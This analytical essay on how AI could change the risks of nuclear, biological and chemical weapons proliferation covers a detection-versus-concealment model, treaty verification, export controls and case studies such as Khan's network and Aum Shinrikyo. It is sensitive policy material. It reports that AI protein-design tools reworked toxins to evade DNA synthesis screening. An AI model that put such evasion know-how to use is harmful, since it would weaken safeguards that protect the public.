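P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the gap starts at -30 and detectors are well ahead. The ability to hide then follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, because even excellent AI could not remove every physical limit:

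P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 exp(-g t))

A higher g means faster progress. Detection improves in jumps because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. D rises by 5 points after three years and by another 4 after seven.

The next formula converts the gap into the chance that others detect a programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is a floor, so even a very well hidden programme has a 10% chance of being found. The chance is 55% when detectors and hiders are level, 98% when detectors lead by 10 points, and 12% when hiders lead by 10.

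Equation 2 in the paper gives this function with the wrong sign, so detection becomes more likely as the hiders' lead grows, reaching 98% at a lead of 10 points. Equation 5 corrects the sign and adds the floor, and the paper's results match equation 5.

The model also needs a rate at which states start secret programmes. The basic version uses 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years. A second version lets the rate rise when hiding becomes easier:

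attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + exp(-0.1 × (gap - 40)))]

If hiders are far ahead, the rate approaches 0.20 a year, four times the basic rate. The expected number of undetected attempts is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

Allison and Herzog ran the model with three rates of AI progress. They also tested heavy investment in detection. In that case, detection improves by 12 points after one year, 10 after three and another 10 after six, and the response to the gap is sharper. The dates in the third column follow from their equations. The last four columns show the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

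| AI progress | Doubling time for P | Hiders overtake detectors after | Basic version | Heavy investment | More states tempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts in ten years corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one, and 1.44 corresponds to a 76% chance. The model does not estimate whether the states would succeed in building a bomb.

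For the version in which more states are tempted, the printed parameters give about 0.20, 0.42 and 1.34 instead of 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44, but the pattern is the same.

### What drives the results

In the model, detectors catch nearly every programme while they lead, but about 90% of programmes escape once hiders are clearly ahead. The basic results are therefore roughly 0.045 (the attempt rate of 0.05 times the escape rate of 0.90) multiplied by the number of years in which hiders lead. With slow progress, hiders lead for 3.7 of the ten years, which gives 0.17.

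This also explains why fast progress looks only moderately dangerous in the basic version. That version assumes one attempt every twenty years, so it can't produce more than 0.45 undetected attempts per decade, however good AI becomes. The higher figure of 1.44 comes from assuming that more states will try.

Heavy investment in detection looks almost perfect when AI progress is slow, but that result depends on the ten-year limit. Without further upgrades to detectors, hiders would overtake them about four months after the decade ended. When progress is fast, the same investment delays the overtaking by only about four months. In the scenario where more states are tempted, it still cuts the expected number of attempts from 1.44 to 0.90, mainly through deterrence, because a smaller gap tempts fewer states.

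Allison and Herzog write that raising the detection floor from 0.10 to 0.15 would halve the risk under fast AI progress, but this does not follow from their equations. The floor only limits the chance that a programme escapes detection, and raising it would lower that limit from 0.90 to 0.85. The risk would therefore fall by about 6%, for example from 0.40 to 0.38. Their own sensitivity test is consistent with this smaller effect, since lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0.05 raised the risk by only about a quarter. Raising the floor is still worthwhile, but it would reduce the risk much less than they claim.

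The model's parameters are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They assume that about ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. They support the resulting attempt rate with the number of programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found.

The model's starting gap of -30 is also hard to reconcile with history. It implies that a programme begun today has a less than one in 100,000 chance of escaping detection. Other countries missed Iraq's programme, and although detection has improved since then, it is unlikely to be that good. If the real gap is closer to zero, those hiding a programme need less help from AI to overtake those looking for it.

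The least certain assumption is how quickly AI improves a state's ability to hide a secret programme. The medium rate is based on the doubling of transistor counts and the time between two OpenAI models, and the fast rate on how quickly some AI abilities have doubled. Neither rate measures how well anyone can conceal an enrichment plant. At the fast rate, hiders would overtake detectors in 2026, but a successful secret programme would leave no public evidence that this had happened. AI models have continued to improve quickly, but that alone does not show which rate is right.

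The model is more useful for showing where AI could weaken detection. Nuclear programmes are fairly easy to detect now, so AI that helped states hide them could make a large difference. Biological programmes were already hard to find, so AI that made them harder to find would change less. AI's effect on detection could therefore be larger for nuclear weapons, even if nuclear programmes remained easier to detect than biological ones.

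### Tracing an attack to its source

Attribution means establishing who made or used a weapon. It would be obvious that a nuclear attack had happened. Science History Institute's *Armageddon's Fingerprints* points out that even in 1949, before satellites existed, the Soviet Union could not hide its first atomic test.

Investigators would then turn to nuclear forensics, which *Nuclear Forensic Science* (Kristo, Gaffney and colleagues, 2016) describes as identifying the origin of nuclear material found outside official control. Few countries can make such material, so the list of possible sources is short. Forensics can also test a false account of who carried out an attack. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, in The National Interest, gives the example of a state that secretly carries out a nuclear attack and blames a non-state actor.

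But knowing where material was made does not prove who used it. If a terrorist group stole plutonium from a government laboratory, forensics might identify the laboratory but not the thieves.

Investigators of a suspected biological attack must first establish whether an attack happened at all, which was still in dispute ten years after the Sverdlovsk accident. The FBI took until 2010 to close the case of the 2001 anthrax letters, even though the investigators were working in their own country and the attack was plainly deliberate, since someone had posted anthrax to American news organisations and politicians. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters, but he had died in 2008 without facing trial.

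Chemical attacks probably fall between nuclear and biological ones in how easily the attacker is found. Many agents cause symptoms quickly, so investigators can reach the scene while evidence remains. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the mix of substances left as an agent breaks down can also indicate how it was made. That would narrow the search, but several groups might use the same process.

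### What this does to deterrence

A threat of retaliation deters only attackers who expect others to identify them. In the simplest case, an attacker holds back if:

chance of being identified × cost of retaliation > gain from the attack

If an attacker has a 90% chance of being identified, retaliation that would harm them only slightly more than they gain from the attack is enough to deter them. If the chance is 10%, the harm has to be more than ten times the gain. Biological attackers are harder to identify, so the threat of retaliation deters them less, and defence has to rely more on vaccines, treatment and early detection of outbreaks.

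The threat of retaliation also deters states better than small groups, since a group whose members expect to die has little to lose. Nuclear forensics may still help prevent nuclear terrorism, because a government that might sell or give fissile material to terrorists has reason to fear that others would trace the material back to it.

The risk of detection can also deter a state from starting a programme. Allison and Herzog draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that build up civilian technology and postpone the decision to build a bomb, states that hide a weapons programme and states that race openly for a bomb. When detection is strong, a hidden programme is more likely to be found, so a cautious state has more reason to stay within the law and postpone the decision.

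However, attacking a known nuclear site can backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they began enriching uranium in secret because of the attack. They had an interest in blaming Israel, and Davis and Kay say that Iraq's original intentions for the reactor remain unknown. Whatever its motives, Iraq replaced a visible reactor under inspection with an enrichment programme that other countries missed.

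### How AI could help detectors

AI is already useful for nuclear monitoring. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for suspicious purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, including computer models of facilities that can help reveal unusual activity.

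Finding a secret site remains harder. Systems that combine AI with heat-sensing satellites have shown early promise, but states disguise their sites. Allison and Herzog also expect inspection agencies to adopt AI more slowly than the states they monitor. Anyone can use a commercial model, while an inspection agency has to validate a new tool, get governments to accept it and protect companies' secrets. Allison and Herzog propose a joint programme of governments, inspection agencies and technology companies to speed up adoption by inspectors.

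The same kind of AI would probably help less in chemistry and biology, where innocent sites outnumber secret ones by much more than in the nuclear field. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI tool correctly flags 90% of secret weapons sites and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If a region has 50 nuclear sites and 10,000 chemical plants, with one secret weapons site in each group, the tool would wrongly flag about 100 chemical plants but, on average, fewer than one nuclear site.

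| | Nuclear sites | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to check | 50 | 10,000 |
| Expected false alarms | About 0.5 | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged site is a weapons site | About 65% | Under 1% |

Inspectors could follow up every nuclear alarm, but they would need other evidence to decide which chemical plants and biological laboratories to visit. Even a visit might not establish what a biological laboratory was for.

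In biology, AI may be more useful after a release than before one. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense hopes for earlier warnings of outbreaks. These would not identify the attacker, but they would let investigators collect samples and interview patients sooner. Meselson's team could not begin its investigation at Sverdlovsk until thirteen years after the release.

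## Treaties, inspections and export controls

Nearly every country belongs to the three main treaties on these weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors, but the biological convention has none, although many analysts expect AI to help most in biology. This is another reason to rank nuclear risk below biological risk, though the nuclear regime has suffered serious setbacks over the past eighteen months.

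### What each treaty requires

The NPT treats its members unequally, whereas the chemical and biological weapons conventions ban those weapons for all members. Under the NPT, the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

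The organisations behind the treaties differ even more than the rules. The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025). The biological convention has no equivalent organisation, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit, which prepares meetings and collects members' reports, has four staff. In the table, figures marked "about" are rounded and date from the mid-2020s.

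| | Nuclear (NPT, 1970) | Chemical (CWC, 1997) | Biological (BWC, 1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 191, counting North Korea | 193 | 189 |
| What it bans | Acquiring nuclear weapons, or helping others to | Developing, making, holding or using the weapons | Developing, making, holding and, in effect, using the weapons |
| Who is exempt | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Nobody | Nobody |
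| Declarations | All nuclear material and facilities | Weapons, past programmes and relevant industrial plants | Annual reports, which at most 113 members have filed for any year |
| Routine inspections | About 3,000 visits a year | 210 industry inspections in 2026 | None |
| Inspections on suspicion | Special inspection | Challenge inspection | Only through the Security Council |
| Staff | About 2,500 for all the IAEA's work | About 500 | 4 |
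| Yearly budget | About €160 million for safeguards | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification | About $2 million |
| Response to violations | IAEA board reports to the Security Council | Members can suspend a violator's rights or refer the case to the UN | Members can complain to the Security Council |

The IAEA inspects some 1,300 facilities and other locations, on average more than twice a year each. More than 4,000 chemical plants are open to inspection, but 210 visits a year would reach only about one in twenty, though plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals are visited more often. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) gives 241 inspections a year as the norm before the pandemic, a level the budget restores only in 2027. Thirty-two OPCW members are behind with their payments.

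Both inspectorates mostly check sites that governments have declared. They have stronger powers for suspicious cases but have hardly used them. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Under the chemical convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Through 2025 no member had done so, perhaps because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return.

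Serious violations of any of the treaties go to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The biological convention depends on the Council most, since its members have no inspectors to turn to first. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the three Western permanent members voted against.

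### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

When governments negotiated the biological convention around 1970, few thought the weapons useful enough to justify inspections. Governments changed their minds in the 1990s, after learning about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The convention's members then spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and might expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

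The American argument has a sound technical basis, because vaccine and weapons laboratories look so alike. The protocol's supporters thought inspections would force a country hiding a programme to do more to disguise it, and would give a country under false suspicion a way to answer, even if they could not prove its innocence. Without inspections, an honest country has the same problem the United States had in 1972, when it could not convince Moscow of its innocence.

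Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports broad support for the draft, but also objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. The United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Less than a year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

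Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also disagree about export restrictions. The convention prohibits them from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but also requires them to share biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some members want easier access to such supplies, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

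Disputes over procedure have sometimes been enough to block progress under the Biological Weapons Convention. At their annual meeting in December 2025, member states could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They adopted their closing report on the first of three planned days, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

By the end of August 2026 the working group had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of its draft text (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). That figure overstates the progress, because members can withdraw their agreement to every part if they fail to agree on the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

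If adopted, the draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but no inspectorate. Delegates were still settling what future discussions of verification might cover. The group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by mentioning recent reports of AI-designed viruses. He also warned that proposals that missed the 2027 review conference might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. AI models are improving on a scale of months, so the convention will probably have no way to check compliance during the period when the risk changes most.

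CBW Events makes the best case for the Biological Weapons Convention as it stands by pointing out that biological weapons have not become widespread in the fifty years since it took effect. How much the treaty contributed to this is unclear. States may have avoided the weapons because nobody can aim a contagious agent. A member of the convention also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

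### Chemical weapons since 2013

Inspections are not enough to stop a weapon. Chemical weapons have a worse record than biological ones, even though only the chemical convention has routine inspections. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria then joined the chemical convention under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction, but it went on using chemical weapons as a member.

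OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 known problems with Syria's chemical weapons declarations remain open and that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. In January 2026, OPCW investigators said that the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had controlled the helicopter used in a 2016 attack that injured 35 people. It was the seventh incident they had investigated.

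Most of the recent progress in Syria followed the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. The new authorities have let the OPCW back in and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. Eleven years of treaty obligations had not produced this level of access, which is still imperfect. When inspectors went to a military base in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

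The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. In Ukraine it has confirmed CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans in warfare, in battlefield samples. It has not investigated allegations from Sudan's civil war because it cannot act on its own initiative and no member has made a sufficiently substantiated request.

Governments have also used poisons against individuals. In February 2026 five European countries concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. That July Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Navalny's poisoning and the 2018 nerve-agent attack on a former spy in England, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies responsibility for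 both.

Inspections removed most of Syria's stockpile, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in 2023. But inspections could not stop the Syrian government, which saw a military use for the remainder and was protected by Russia's veto. When comparing the three regimes, a treaty's inspection budget is therefore a poor guide to how well its members obey it.

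### Controls on supplies, and how they leak

Export controls aim to stop a weapons programme earlier, by restricting what it can buy.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines cover two lists of exports. The first covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as enrichment equipment, which members should sell only if the buyer accepts inspections. The second covers ordinary industrial goods that a nuclear programme could also use. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government enforces them under its own law.

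The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. The first contains warfare agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and the third contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Trade rules are strictest for the first. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Union, adds controls on precursors. It began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with imported ingredients and used them against Iran. It later added pathogens, toxins and biological equipment to its lists. China and Russia are not members.

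A newer control in biology is synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. This is the closest biological equivalent to controls on fissile material, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical DNA. However, screening is voluntary in most countries. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered officials to revise it in May 2025. Screening also cannot stop someone who gets a dangerous organism from nature or a laboratory freezer.

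Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded nuclear controls for well over a decade, although they look much tighter than the controls described above. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in uranium enrichment and took centrifuge designs home. After helping to build Pakistan's own programme, he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a bomb. His network ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

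Khan's three customers had very different results. Libya had designs, parts and money, but when it gave up its programme at the end of 2003 it had not enriched any significant amount of uranium. Iran had many more engineers and built an enrichment industry on what Khan sold it. The controls did not stop the equipment from reaching either country, but Libya lacked people with the skills to use it. AI might lower that second barrier.

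Governments responded in 2004 with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and their ingredients from non-state actors. Allison and Herzog add that the Khan affair led to better methods of combining trade, shipping and network data.

### Which controls AI weakens

Guards, seals and stock-taking still mostly work when nuclear knowledge spreads, but controls that depend on few people having the right expertise become much less effective. Each treaty regime uses both kinds of control, in different proportions.

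The nuclear regime relies most on controlling material, and its controls on equipment are weaker. Allison and Herzog expect that AI, combined with 3D printing, could let states make parts at home that they now have to import, and so get around trade controls. No case of this is publicly known, and a state would still need to make thousands of precise parts work together. But domestic production would undermine the suppliers' control lists and eliminate purchases that intelligence agencies watch for.

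Export rules in many countries cover technical know-how as well as goods, but they generally exempt information that is already public. A language model that collects and explains public information can therefore give useful help without a controlled export. Open-weight models make this gap harder to close, because a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In chemistry, AI puts the most strain on controls that rely on lists of chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whatever its origin, as the OPCW's director-general said of epibatidine. But routine inspections and trade controls concentrate on named substances, and epibatidine is not on the convention's lists, called schedules. AI tools that propose new toxic molecules will increase the number of unlisted chemicals that are banned as weapons. Governments have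 to agree to add a chemical to the schedules, which is slower than generating candidate molecules. In December 2024 the OPCW set up a working group on AI, whose report covers the prediction of molecular properties and automated laboratories.

Synthesis screening has a similar weakness. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rework known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then issued updates that caught most but not all of the redesigned versions. Screening companies can fix such gaps in months, much faster than governments can amend a treaty.

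The usual comparison is right that the biological regime would be weakened most if expertise became easier to get. The regime has no inspectors, its supply controls are partial, and nobody can account for living organisms by weight as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Its main protection has been that few people had both the skill and the wish to make biological weapons.

### The nuclear regime after the strikes on Iran

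Allison and Herzog credit a robust nonproliferation regime with holding the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. They wrote that in the summer of 2025, just after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the regime has come under severe strain since then.

Before the strikes, inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had declared and how highly enriched it was. The IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. At 60%, it would contain:

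440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

The material amounts to 10.6 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, enough for roughly ten bombs after some further enrichment. Inspectors normally check such material about once a month, but the agency has not verified this stock for almost eighteen months.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but there is a fourth, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but never did. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

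A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further attacks on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). But Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

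The dispute also caused the NPT's review conference in New York to fail that spring. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes four weeks of talks that ended on 22 May without an agreed document. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the result "disastrous for this regime". It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

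"Disastrous" may be too strong a word for the failure of the 2026 NPT Review Conference. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) explains that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which he thinks should not be their focus. The failure also changed no member's obligations, and inspections elsewhere continue as before.

The situation in Iran is more serious because it affects controls on nuclear material, which were supposed to be the strongest part of the nuclear regime. These controls work only while inspectors can count the material. In Iran that ended, for reasons unrelated to AI, when two nuclear-armed states attacked sites under inspection and Iran then shut the inspectors out. Other governments may now conclude that inspections give an attacker a list of targets, or that a country with a finished bomb is safer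 than one with a declared stockpile. Either conclusion would make more states want a secret programme, and that assumption raised the risk most in Allison and Herzog's model.

The nuclear regime is probably still about as strong against terrorists as the usual comparison assumes, since guards and accounting at most of the world's sites are unaffected. But it is weaker than it was in early 2025 against a state that already has enrichment skills. Such a state can build up its technology while staying inside the treaty, and the regime's ability to restrain it depends on inspectors keeping their access and the great powers agreeing on enforcement. When Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

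## States and non-state groups as beneficiaries

Writers on nuclear proliferation mostly worry about governments, while writers on biological weapons mostly worry about terrorists and lone individuals. Comparisons of the two risks therefore often compare different people as well as different weapons. AI helps a would-be proliferator only if it lowers the barrier stopping them, and that barrier depends on who they are.

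### What stops each actor

The table names the main barrier for each actor and weapon, and whether AI affects it. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Fissile material. AI does not help. | Laboratory skill and a place to work. AI helps a little with the skill. | Ingredients and safe handling. AI helps a little. |
| Organised group | Fissile material. AI might help plan a theft, but cannot remove guards. | Obtaining, growing and spreading an agent. AI helps if members have training. | Making enough agent of good quality. AI helps if the group has chemists. |
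| Poorer state | A uranium or plutonium industry. AI helps with engineering, not with building the plant. | Turning an agent into a reliable weapon. AI helps mainly with earlier research. | Bulk ingredients under export control. AI helps a little. |
| Latent state | Discovery before the weapon is ready. AI could help with speed and concealment. | The decision to break a treaty. AI matters mostly after that. | The decision to break a treaty. AI matters mostly after that. |
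| Nuclear-armed state | None, since it has the weapons. AI could help refine them. | The decision to break a treaty. After that, AI could help design new agents. | The decision to break a treaty. After that, AI could help design unlisted agents. |

AI does little to help an actor overcome the main barrier to nuclear weapons until that actor has a nuclear industry. For biological and chemical weapons, AI starts to matter much earlier, once a group includes trained people.

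Bajema and Zarka also expected AI to help people with intermediate expertise most. They had in mind scientists who know their subject but not how to make a weapon from it, and people with some background in chemistry. Such people know enough to use good advice and still have gaps it can fill. Beginners often can't use it, and established weapons laboratories need it less. For the same reason, Bajema and Zarka thought AI might do more for a country newly seeking nuclear weapons than for the established nuclear powers, which perfected their designs long ago.

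### Aum Shinrikyo

The wealthy Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025), it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere at its peak, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, surrounded himself with doctors, lawyers and scientists from leading universities. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It draws largely on interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, held with former senior members, some of them on death row. Asahara at first claimed that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, but later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive. After the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 election, he decided that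 the cult should start the apocalypse itself.

Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear plans failed. The cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but even if it had found a rich deposit, it would still have had to enrich the uranium. Its contacts in Russia did not get it any weapon-grade material either. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, by Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, concludes that money, and even a safe haven in a friendly state, does not guarantee that a group will get a nuclear weapon. Sophisticated terrorists looking for material fell for scams, and Russian stocks appear to have been more secure than many Western analysts alleged.

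AI advice would almost certainly not have given Aum a nuclear weapon. The cult could have learned from a model that prospecting was hopeless, or that a seller was probably a fraud, but it could not have used the model to find a genuine seller. Accurate advice might even have done harm by leading the cult to spend its money on chemical weapons sooner.

The cult's biological attacks failed for several reasons. From 1990 it sprayed large quantities of what it hoped was botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, around Tokyo. The releases seem to have harmed nobody, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a strain that could cause disease. He adds that the attacks would probably have failed anyway because the cult's methods of growing and spreading the material were crude. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked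 practical experience with bacteria.

AI might have supplied some of the missing knowledge. In a hypothetical case where a group has to clear four independent hurdles and has a 20% chance at each, its chance of success is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If AI doubles each chance to 40%, the total rises sixteenfold to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, but the group still fails about 97% of the time.

Advice also helps a group only if someone acts on it. The cult tested its supposed toxin on mice, which showed no ill effects. One member reportedly fell into a production tank, nearly drowned and showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult released the material anyway. An AI model that pointed out the problem would have told the leaders what their own tests had already shown.

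The cult succeeded only with sarin. In 1994 it used sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and sickening more than 6,000; a fourteenth victim died in 2020. This fell far short of Asahara's aim of bringing on Armageddon and overthrowing the government. The sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

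In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that the cult did better with chemistry because trained chemists can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult therefore had less need of an AI model simply to make sarin. It might have used one to make a better product, and it had the staff and equipment to act on what it learned. Of the three programmes, AI advice would most plausibly have led to more deaths in the chemical one, although the number of people exposed would still have limited the toll. Help with the biological programme could have done much more damage, but only if it had fixed nearly every problem.

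It is uncertain how far other groups would repeat these mistakes. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the failings of the nuclear and chemical programmes on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership, none of which better information would fix. But these were also peculiarities of one cult. Bleek thinks the cult's biological programme failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, and warns that later groups may be less inept. He also notes that the cult kept trying after each failure. When neighbours complained about a foul-smelling substance falling from the roof of a cult building, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

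### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

Narang describes three strategies for states that want a nuclear weapon or want to keep the option open: hedging (building up civilian technology and putting off the decision), hiding (building an arsenal in secret) and sprinting (racing for a bomb openly). Allison and Herzog note that states can change strategy. A hedging state may start to hide if it thinks inspectors and intelligence agencies have become easier to fool. A hiding state that fears exposure may stop, but it may instead sprint, so better detection can unintentionally speed up a weapons program.

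A latent state has less to learn from AI than other proliferators, because it already has nuclear engineers and, in many cases, working plants. Its problem is the dangerous period between deciding to build a weapon and having one, when other countries can still intervene. They can stop it only if:

time to discover the programme + time to act < time to finish the weapon

Suppose, with invented figures, that a latent state needs 12 months to finish a nuclear weapon, while other countries need 3 months to discover the programme and 6 more to act, which leaves them 3 months to spare. If AI shortens the work to 8 months, they act a month too late. They are also a month too late if AI does not speed up the work but keeps it hidden for 7 months instead of 3.

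A country with no nuclear industry might need ten years to build a weapon. Shortening that by a third would save it more than three years but still leave its opponents more than six in which to find the programme. The same improvement therefore matters much more to a country that is already close to having a weapon.

A state hiding its program would benefit most from AI that reduces the number of specialists and foreign purchases it needs. A state sprinting for a bomb would benefit from speed, though a plant can enrich uranium only so fast however good its engineers are. For a hedging state, a shorter final step makes waiting more attractive, since it can stay inside the treaty and still expect to get a weapon in time. AI could therefore bring more states close to a bomb without increasing the number that have one.

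### Montgomery's doubts about new technology

States often fail to make good use of the technology they acquire. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the process into four stages:

- diffusion, when new users get access to a technology;
- adoption, when they put it into production or widespread use;
- integration, when they change their existing systems to include it;
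- stabilisation, when other countries react and contain the effects.

A programme can stall at any stage. Adoption requires tacit knowledge and a suitable industrial base. Integration requires competent government and a strong reason to continue. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

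Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, which he argues slowed its customers down, although it looks like the clearest case of technology spreading the bomb. Khan had taken a centrifuge design from the Netherlands that its owners had abandoned. His plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own in favour of Khan's and, by Scott Kemp's estimate, took six years to complete it. Countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

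The Khan network's customers were also easier to detect because they all used the same parts, and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they tracked the shipment they seized in 2003 all the way from the factory. What they learned also helped in the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plants.

The overall result was less of a success for nonproliferation than Montgomery claims. Libya gave up, but Iran went on to accumulate the highly enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer account for, and Montgomery grants that centrifuges have no doubt enlarged North Korea's arsenal. The case shows that imported technology can set a programme back by years, but not that the programme would have been better off without it in the end.

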